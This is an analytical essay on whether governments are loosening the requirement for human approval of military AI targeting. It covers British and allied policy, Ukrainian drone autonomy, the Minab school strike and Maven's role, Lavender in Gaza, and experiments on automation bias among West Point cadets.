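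The review is therefore weak evidence of erosion in any of the three senses. It does show that the ministry was willing to use a broad definition of autonomy when deciding which rules to simplify, two years after refusing to adopt one for weapons. The ministry defined autonomous systems as those that can "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making", which describes many drones that the 2017 doctrine would have called automated.

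### What Al Carns said

Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister and a former Marine, spoke to the Financial Times in Riga on 27 May 2026, after a drone industry summit. He said, "I always say there must be a human in the loop," but added that armed forces also needed to be able to remove that person "when required" because Britain's adversaries "won't care" about keeping one.

Carns qualified the remark by saying that it fitted existing policy. Britain had strict rules on autonomous weapons, he said, and "we'll stick to them". He also said that some British weapons already had significant autonomy, because their missiles could "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". The phrase "exceptional circumstances" is the newspaper's summary of his position. In the published quotations, Carns did not give an example of when the human should come out of the loop or say who would decide.

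The newspaper opened its story by reporting that ministers were re-examining a constraint under which humans should always choose the targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described this as a plan to consider lifting "requirements" that humans do so. The 2022 policy contains no such requirement, so Carns was right that taking a human out of the loop could be consistent with it. His reassurance that there "must" be a human in the loop was less accurate, because it either expressed a preference or described a rule that Britain does not have.

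According to the Financial Times, some officials wanted to go further and make human involvement itself optional. That would break with the 2022 policy, which requires some human involvement in every weapon that picks its own targets, even if people only set limits in advance. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that removing people from targeting decisions could put "significant pressure" on legal rules on responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. The newspaper also reported that, according to international lawyers, no specific British commitment expressly bans removing them.

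The interview shows a change in what officials say, but it does not show that the rule has changed. The comment about existing missiles suggests that British practice had departed from the simple promise well before 2026.

Andy Burnham has since become prime minister, and his ministers have expanded military AI without announcing a new standard of human control. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes two agreements from his first months in office. One, signed in August, lets Britain train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. The other, announced in September, is a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces put AI into use.

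In October, an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office answered that it promoted "safe, legal and ethical" use. The reply, published as UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), lists UN discussions, work with NATO and practical measures to reduce risk, but does not mention human control or involvement. The omission may mean little, since the question was about international cooperation.

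### The Digital Targeting Web

Britain's largest step towards faster targeting is the Digital Targeting Web, a network that would connect sensors with "deciders", the people who choose what to do about a target, and "effectors", the weapons or other means of acting against it. Much of the network is decision support. *The Defence Investment Plan*, published by the UK Ministry of Defence in 2026, allocates £1.8 billion to the web over four years. It also allocates more than £5 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, including up to 24 armed drones to fly alongside Apache helicopters.

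The UK Ministry of Defence's public descriptions give people a central role in this network. The ministry told POST, Parliament's science and technology office, that the web would help people make and prioritise decisions. In one hypothetical example, a Royal Navy ship detects enemy drones approaching an island base and destroys some, but others get past. Digital systems automatically send the ship's data to a headquarters, where human decision-makers confirm the threat. When addressing industry, the ministry put more weight on speed. In its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), it wrote that sharing data on a large scale "allows us to act faster than our adversaries", and that the web would support automation and machine learning.

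In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, reported on slides it had obtained about the project, which contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". Six months earlier, Carns had described the opposite arrangement, in which the human was normally in the loop and came out when required.

How serious this is depends on which tasks the phrase covers. If it refers to moving and sorting data, it fits the ministry's example, in which nobody has to forward the ship's report by hand. If it refers to approving strikes, it contradicts the public account and goes well beyond what Carns said. The slogan on the slide is evidence of what the project's planners wanted, but it does not authorise anyone to use a weapon.

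The 2022 policy could also apply to the web. Its requirement covers "weapons which identify, select and attack targets", and software that only recommends a target is not obviously a weapon. But if a human no longer made the decision, the sensors, software and missiles would together perform all three functions. The ministry would then have to either treat the whole chain as a weapon and decide what human involvement was appropriate, or argue that no single part of it was covered.

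The Bureau also reported that the ministry's AI ethics panel had last met in December 2025. The ministry set up the panel while preparing the 2022 policy, to advise the senior official in charge of AI policy. According to the Bureau, the panel did not meet in the months when Carns gave the interview and the ministry settled its spending on the web. The investment plan mentions a new AI Expert Advisory Group in a passage about outside expertise and specialist staff, but the passage does not mention ethics.

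The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, has studied whether the web will work. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, written by Noah Sylvia in November 2026, found strong foundations but gaps in implementation. The government had committed to a first usable version in 2026 and a working web in 2027. Sylvia recommended giving the project's leaders more authority over budgets, publishing common technical standards, making up for shortages of digital skills and testing the connections at a realistic scale. None of the study's eight main recommendations concerns who approves a strike. An earlier RUSI study, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, did urge armed forces to balance speed with legal and ethical safeguards. It also recommended changing how they delegate authority to allow rapid, large-scale operations. Delegation can keep a human in the loop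 while moving the decision to somebody more junior.

Parts of this approach are already in use. British troops in Estonia use Project ASGARD, which links surveillance, AI and long-range weapons, and the ministry credits it with reducing the time they need to detect a target, decide and strike. Drone Wars UK reported that 26 companies had won contracts to develop software for the "decide" stage of the Army's targeting. The group's director, Chris Cole, said in comments carried by Computer Weekly that faster decisions significantly erode human oversight and will "inevitably" lead to more civilian casualties. The contracts alone cannot establish that. Quicker communications might save the time while the decider takes as long as before, or the decider might spend less time on checks. The ministry's plan does not break the time down by stage, so it gives reason to suspect that oversight is eroding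 in practice but does not prove it.

The investment plan promises "clear policy frameworks" on dependable AI and its responsible use. If the new policies drop the requirement for human involvement or make it optional, Britain will have weakened its written rule as well as its language.

### NATO and other countries

NATO has never promised to keep a human in the loop. Its 2021 AI strategy set out principles that it kept when it revised the strategy in 2024. They call for appropriate judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They resemble the Pentagon's principles and leave each member to decide when a person must approve an attack. The Financial Times and Semafor reported in 2026 that member states were debating whether to relax their ethical constraints. Those reports are evidence that discussion within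 the alliance is changing, but NATO's common text never contained a stricter rule to repeal.

France took a position similar to Britain's old doctrine. In 2021 the ethics committee that advises the armed forces ministry recommended that France renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that could change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by commanders. It accepted weapons that identify targets and open fire within limits that commanders have set. France would give up little by renouncing the first kind, because few commanders would want a weapon that could rewrite its orders. The second kind can include weapons with a human out of the loop.

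Germany's wording leaves similar room. The coalition that took office in 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely removed from human control, and promised to work for an international ban on them. It did not say that a person must approve each engagement, and a weapon that follows a commander's preset limits is arguably not "completely" removed from control. Neither the French nor the German text is evidence of a retreat, because neither replaced a firmer promise to keep a human in the loop.

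Australia adopted a new policy in March 2026. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) sets out a risk-based approach that "preserves individual accountability" for decisions and outcomes involving AI. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, summarises the policy's three requirements as lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. The article supports the policy but raises concerns about what it leaves to commanders. Australia is still reviewing the doctrine that would turn the principles into a targeting procedure. Until the review is finished, officers may have to devise their own way of checking the software's recommendations and still answer for the result. Individual accountability establishes who is responsible, but not how long an officer should spend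 on a target or what to check.

New Zealand's defence force has been more open about the changes it expects. In a briefing to Parliament reported in RNZ's *'Machines will play an increasing role in targeting'* (2026), it described teams of people and machines, and drones that use satellites to engage with targets before a human pulls the trigger. A person would still fire, but machines would do more of the work beforehand. The defence force also warned of ethical difficulties. Because the briefing is a forecast, it doesn't show that any rule or practice has changed.

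In Israel the dispute is about practice. Israeli diplomats have told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that human judgment will remain part of the process throughout a weapon's life, a phrase that can cover design and testing as well as the attack. The army has been more specific about its targeting software. After journalists reported in 2024 that it had used a system called Lavender to help select people as targets in Gaza, it replied that such systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently. Cole and Wilkinson note that human rights organisations have linked the system's reported use to thousands of civilian deaths and that Israel denies the allegations. If the reports are accurate, human control weakened while the official requirement for human checks stayed in place.

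None of these texts commits a government to human approval of every conventional strike. Britain and France made a firmer commitment on nuclear weapons in 2022, when they and the United States told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. The British and French commitment stayed on record when the United States dropped similar wording from its Political Declaration a year later.

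## Why do militaries want to relax the requirement?

Neither the United States nor Britain requires a person to approve every conventional engagement, so armed forces that argue against such a requirement are opposing a proposed rule and a public expectation. Their case is strongest for guns that shoot down incoming missiles and weakest for weapons that search for people among civilians. Some of their arguments justify only exceptions for particular weapons, while others, if correct, would justify dropping the requirement entirely.

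### Speed and defensive guns

A missile that flies at one kilometre a second and first appears on a ship's radar 20 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. In that time the crew must notice it, confirm that it is hostile and decide to fire, and the gun must hit it. If five missiles arrive at once, the crew has about four seconds for each.

Navies accepted decades ago that people cannot always respond to threats fast enough. An operator normally controls the Phalanx gun directly, according to Horowitz. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than a human could. That one decision covers every shot until somebody switches back. The US Navy has used Phalanx in the Red Sea to protect ships from Houthi missiles.

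A person watching the gun in automatic mode is on the loop, but could rarely veto a particular shot in time. The supervisor's real power is to turn that mode off. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, adds that anti-missile weapons and the active protection systems that defend vehicles against incoming fire often need no human in or on the loop. A rule requiring direct human control of every attack would therefore prohibit weapons that Wood considers unobjectionable.

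These weapons work under unusual conditions, however. Summers (2026) notes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that automated air defences complete engagements alone only within narrow limits, using parameters that a person set in advance. Their usual targets are objects flying towards the defender. An attacker planning to strike a building or a convoy can usually choose the moment and may miss an opportunity by waiting, whereas a ship that delays its defence may be destroyed. The argument from speed supports an exception, which treaty drafters would have to define, for defence against incoming weapons, but it gives little support to autonomy in planned attacks.

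### Jamming in Ukraine

A jammer drowns out a drone operator's signal by broadcasting powerful radio energy on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. A drone that loses its link can crash, abort or continue alone. A strict approval rule forbids it to attack unless someone approved the engagement before the link was lost.

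Jamming can cause heavy drone losses. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) gives figures from six months with a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from the drone's camera. The team hit its intended target on 43 per cent of sorties and lost the drone to enemy jamming on 31 per cent.

Terminal guidance is the main technical remedy. The pilot selects a target on the screen and software flies the last stretch, which Breaking Defense put at 100 to 1,000 metres. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The gain would be smaller for Jajcay's team, which started with a much higher rate. If every drone the team lost to enemy jamming had hit its target, the team's success rate would have been 74 per cent, so CSIS's figure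 of 70–80 per cent is plausible. But some of CSIS's interviewees make this equipment, and Jajcay's figures describe only one team.

The use of AI guidance on drones has grown quickly. Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000 are known to have had AI guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use to 2025 on small drones and 2026 on mid-range drones. By September 2026, Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, a single mid-range model, in three months. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

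Much of this is compatible with a human in the loop. With VGI-9, a widely used guidance system that CSIS examined, the pilot flies to the area, finds the target, confirms it by eye and only then activates the lock. If jamming cuts the link a second later, a person has already approved the attack. The Norwegian journalist Valle reported in June that pilots still flew drones by hand until the final stretch (*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, 2026). Jamming is therefore a good reason to let a weapon finish an attack that a person has approved, which does not require letting it choose the target.

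Longer-range weapons are harder to classify. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres and detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but Rozouvan does not report whether a person normally confirms each target. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays a Ukrainian ministry's description of drones whose software identifies military equipment in live video during the final phase. The software selects the target if nobody checks that identification.

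At least one attack seems to have been fully autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes ten drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

Armies also have ways to keep control links working despite jamming. *Speed and Risk* (2026) describes drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming. According to Jajcay, the cable can snag, the drone cannot easily circle, and ten kilometres of cable roughly doubles the price. Schwennesen writes in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet, although the video signal remains vulnerable. These methods help at short range. A force that must strike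 200 kilometres away through jamming has a better claim to an exception, provided that software can reliably recognise its targets.

### Swarms

Suppose 100 drones each find a target in the same minute and one operator spends 20 seconds on each request. The last drone would wait about 33 minutes for an answer. By then, its target might have left or its battery might be flat.

In 2023, the Pentagon was already planning to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 through its Replicator programme, to keep pace with China. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) said that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles, especially if armies used swarms.

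In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the standard of "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that the control standard assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them. Their alternative borrows from mission command, the doctrine under which a commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Many Western armies already command people this way.

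The comparison with human subordinates has limits. A lieutenant ordered to clear a road can see that it is full of refugees and refuse to fire, and can be tried for firing anyway. A drone can hold fire only if somebody has foreseen the situation and programmed that response, and nobody can put it on trial. Hepworth and colleagues partly accept this, answering "Yes and No" when they assess whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

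Approving each engagement also doesn't have to mean approving each shot, since one operator could approve an attack by 30 drones on a single column of tanks. If the drones scatter to hunt separately, one approval no longer covers them all, and the army would need more operators. Training them need not take long, since CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in anything from 30 minutes to a day. But Ukraine is short of people and wants to move them out of combat. CSIS also reports that swarms in Ukraine had not progressed beyond small experiments, so the argument from numbers mostly concerns future weapons. It also depends on armies being unable or unwilling to add operators.

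### Competition

If two forces have similar weapons and only one waits for approval, the other may fire first. Al Carns, the British minister, had this in mind when he said that adversaries "won't care" about keeping a human in the loop. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine’s Drone War*, describes a conflict that both sides already fight "at machine speed". Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

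Unlike the argument from speed, this one would apply to almost any weapon. It would also apply to almost any restraint that an opponent ignores, including the duty to spare civilians, which armies must observe even when the enemy does not. Those who rely on it therefore need to show that requiring approval, in particular, puts a force at a serious disadvantage. Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes from request to strike in the best conditions. A 20-second check is a small part of that, and better radios or more reliable drones might save far more time. In an air battle between uncrewed aircraft, a 20-second delay could decide the result.

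Summers, writing about decision-support systems, accepts that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight while using AI to target at machine speed, but concludes that they should redesign that oversight. Summers wants allied governments to agree now which judgments people must keep making. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local community against the troops who depend on its help. A force that drops the policy question to save time may win the engagement but lose allied or local support that matters more.

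Ukraine's conduct is also evidence against the idea that competition forces militaries to give up human approval. Few armies have had a stronger motive to abandon it, yet CSIS found in 2025 that people still made the decisions to engage. The attack near Bakhmut was an exception, and use of the Hornet may have led to many more since.

### Accuracy

Soldiers make mistakes when they are tired, frightened or badly trained. Drone pilots in Ukraine also contend with bad weather and a video delay of two to three seconds, which makes a fast vehicle very hard to hit. Software does not get tired, and CSIS reports that it can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. If machines make fewer errors, a rule that keeps people in charge could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths.

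Ukraine's success rates mostly measure whether a drone reached a target that a person had chosen, so they don't show whether the attack hit the right people. The drones' precision is also limited, since operators expect them to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Engineers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its camouflage, so a good test result may not last.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes making the kind of error that machines might prevent. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

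Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But in close combat on the ground, a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from the context. Horowitz, who wants the Pentagon to adopt more autonomous weapons, makes much the same distinction.

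An army can also use accurate software and keep human approval by having the software warn a person, who then decides. That arrangement does worse than the machine alone only if people overrule correct warnings more often than they catch false ones. Human approval adds little if people accept whatever the machine recommends (automation bias). Neither Ramos nor CSIS measures how often either problem occurs, so the argument from accuracy is strong in principle but supported mainly for ships, aircraft and other distinctive objects.

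### Control in advance

Wood's paper, published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, challenges the assumption behind all these replies, that control requires somebody to be present when the weapon fires. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had already proposed "advance control directives" as a way to preserve responsibility. Wood's argument has four premises:

1. Weapons do not decide anything. They carry out processes that people have set up.
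2. Control need not continue until impact. Soldiers control artillery shells and fire-and-forget missiles, although they cannot recall them.
3. People can rule out many bad outcomes before launch by limiting a weapon's range, explosive charge, operating time, search area and target types.
4. A person who understands the weapon, can reasonably foresee its effects and sets suitable limits is using it to extend their own will.

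Wood concludes that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can watch or stop it. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them, and argues that people have to be in the policy loop. His argument assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and that the weapon does not learn in the field.

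One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A careful commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander could also require several sensors to agree before an attack, or load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must not strike.

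Suppose the commander launches this weapon at ten in the evening, with permission to search one square of farmland for four hours. At eleven, shelling hits a village in the square, and residents fetch a bulldozer to dig out survivors. The weapon detects a heavy machine with a powerful engine and attacks it. The weapon has stayed within its limits, but those limits were justified by the absence of such machines at night, which no longer holds. The law requires the strike to be called off, but nobody is in a position to learn of the change and do so.

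Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, which means the shooter doesn't control the outcome but can still control the gun. But a bullet is in the air for only a second or two, while four hours is long enough for a village to be hit or a unit to surrender. Wood accepts that greater distances and longer times between release and impact require more extensive precautions. On a front that moves every hour, adequate precautions might limit the weapon to a very small area and a few minutes.

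The type of target matters as much as the time. A tank remains the same kind of target all night, but a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes protected from attack, perhaps without any change that the weapon's sensors can detect. In the attack near Bakhmut, the protection of anyone who was not a lawful target depended mostly on the choice of area. That is adequate only if the attackers can be confident that no such person is in the field or will enter it.

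Wood's idea of control is also weaker than many people would expect. He writes that somebody who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the weapon and is using it with gross negligence. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement that users be able to foresee the results. It also means a weapon could pass his test for control and still be unlawful or reckless to use. Wood recognises this, and does not present the paper as a case for such weapons. The paper rebuts the claim that off-the-loop weapons are uncontrolled by definition, but it does not show that the limits a commander sets will usually be good enough.

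### Exceptions or a general relaxation

The argument from speed supports a narrow exception for automatic fire against incoming weapons, and the argument from jamming supports one for drones completing an attack after their operator has chosen the target. The arguments from numbers, competition and accuracy could support a general relaxation, but their supporters have yet to show that armies cannot approve targets in groups or add operators (numbers), that approval causes serious losses (competition), or that software chooses targets better than people do where civilians are present (accuracy). Control in advance could replace approval across many kinds of weapon, but its conditions limit it to short missions, small areas and targets that stay lawful while the weapon searches.

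Officials often defend a broad standard with a narrow example. Britain cited a ship under hypersonic attack, and Horowitz cites the Phalanx gun. These examples are good reasons not to require human approval of every defensive shot, but they don't justify letting an unwatched drone choose which trucks to attack.

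## Does a human who approves a target control the attack?

Requiring human approval protects people only if the approver can recognise a bad target and reject it. That depends on what the approver knows, how long the check lasts and how much the approver trusts the machine. The missile strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026 shows how approval can fail when approvers don't know enough about the target, even with several layers of human review.

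### The strike on the school in Minab

Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes the first morning of the US-Israeli war on Iran. After hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran, teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school called parents to pick up their children. Some pupils were still waiting when munitions struck at least five buildings in the area and collapsed the school. Airwars later identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children.

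The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had been part of the base until it was converted more than ten years earlier. An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. The Decoder reports that the database listed the building as a naval facility, but a source told The Washington Post (2026) that it was listed as a factory.

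A second safeguard had weakened. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, a former official at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

Senior commanders reportedly had a warning as well. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they bypassed alerts in military databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report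 reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, but it relies on the same CNN sources and so does not corroborate them.

People probably reviewed the target more than once. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which the military selects in advance from lists compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise those lists, and reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. However, Albergotti's sources described normal practice and had no record of what reviewers did in this case. Target vetting, a check of the underlying intelligence, is optional, and The Decoder could not establish whether anyone had asked for it.

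### What the Maven system did

The American military planned much of the campaign with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff decide how to strike them. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven also drew on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

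None of this establishes that AI chose the school. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target lists, and thought AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet, where the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Later coverage gave AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that several media reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

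These accounts are compatible. If the database listed the school as a military site, Maven could have recommended it without making an error itself, and a reviewer who trusted the recommendation would have repeated the database's mistake. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role Claude had played, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His opinion fits CNN's report that senior commanders approved the strikes.

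The Pentagon could settle much of this but has published no findings. Cohen reports that two initial damage assessments, finished within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible. A general from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, submitted an investigation to it in April. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. One US official said the investigation was intended to replace it. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The findings were still secret on 26 November. President Trump first said "I don't think it was us" and later accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul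 in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission found in September that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the theory that they had hit it by accident while attacking the base. This finding is consistent with an outdated database, because an attacker can deliberately hit a building while mistaken about its use. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

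On the available evidence, the Minab strike is a stronger argument against relying on human approval than against using AI. The people who approved the strike could have stopped it, but they were working from a false description of the building and had apparently set aside a warning that such descriptions might be false.

### One target every 86 seconds

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they struck one about every 86 seconds on average. It is tempting to read this as the time somebody had to check each target, but it measures only the pace of the strikes. The time available for checking also depends on how many teams work in parallel:

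time per target = number of teams × length of the review period ÷ number of targets

The table applies this to 1,000 targets, assuming that each target goes to one team and that each team handles one target at a time without a break.

| Teams working in parallel | Review during the 24 hours of strikes | Review spread over 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 14 minutes |
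| 20 | 29 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| 500 | 12 hours | 24 hours |

Software can also affect the number of teams. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If staff worked in teams of four, 2,000 people would form 500 teams and could spend 12 hours on each of 1,000 targets. Twenty people would form five teams and have seven minutes for each. An army that uses AI to cut staff can therefore shorten its checks even if it strikes no faster than before. If it keeps the staff and adds the software, it can check more thoroughly. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the Iranian targets.

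Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' review windows were "exceedingly small". He may be right, but the 86-second average isn't enough to confirm it. Staff had compiled many of the targets long before the war, and may have spent hours on a crowded district but only seconds on an isolated radar station.

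The average also does not show what reviewers looked at. At Minab, a reviewer might have studied seven-year-old images for a full day and still missed the school, but might have found it within a minute on a current map. Review time is useful only if the reviewer has, or can get, information that could show the recommendation is wrong.

### Review times in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 magazine how Israel used Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, even though they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

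If that figure was right, a list of 1,000 people would wrongly include about 100. Checking that each person was male would catch any women but miss every man the system had mistaken for a fighter.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and pointed to its requirement for independent checks by analysts. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from later in 2024, write that the first reports' claim that operators had only seconds was "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

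That explanation moves the problem to a different stage. If commanders lower the score at which the system treats somebody as a militant, it will flag more civilians, and analysts may follow every step of the procedure and still approve many of them as targets. Longer reviews would help little if the procedure told analysts to accept weak evidence. The public evidence is not enough to determine which account is right, because one relies on anonymous officers and the military has not released records of how long reviews took or how often analysts rejected a target.

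### Experiments on automation bias

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues tested for both in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. This comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

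Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They measured both errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

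In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate the risk from a faulty system because they include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

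The cadets were no better than the public at using good advice. They reportedly rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 per cent of trials, compared with 45.1 per cent for the public. Those figures are probably too high. The number of trials suggests that the researchers included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and somebody who was already right had no reason to switch. Still, rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

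Training may explain the cadets' advantage. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), while the public barely distinguished between the two. This suggests clear information about a system's reliability can help people who know how to use it. But the researchers did not assign anybody to training, and the cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. Two of the three authors have a stake in the subject, since Horowitz oversaw the rewriting of Directive 3000.09 and Samotin works at West Point.

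In the 9,000-person study, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to algorithms, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make some users too confident.

The design of the software also affects how carefully people check its output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An army that improves its targeting software may therefore need to work harder to keep reviewers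 alert.

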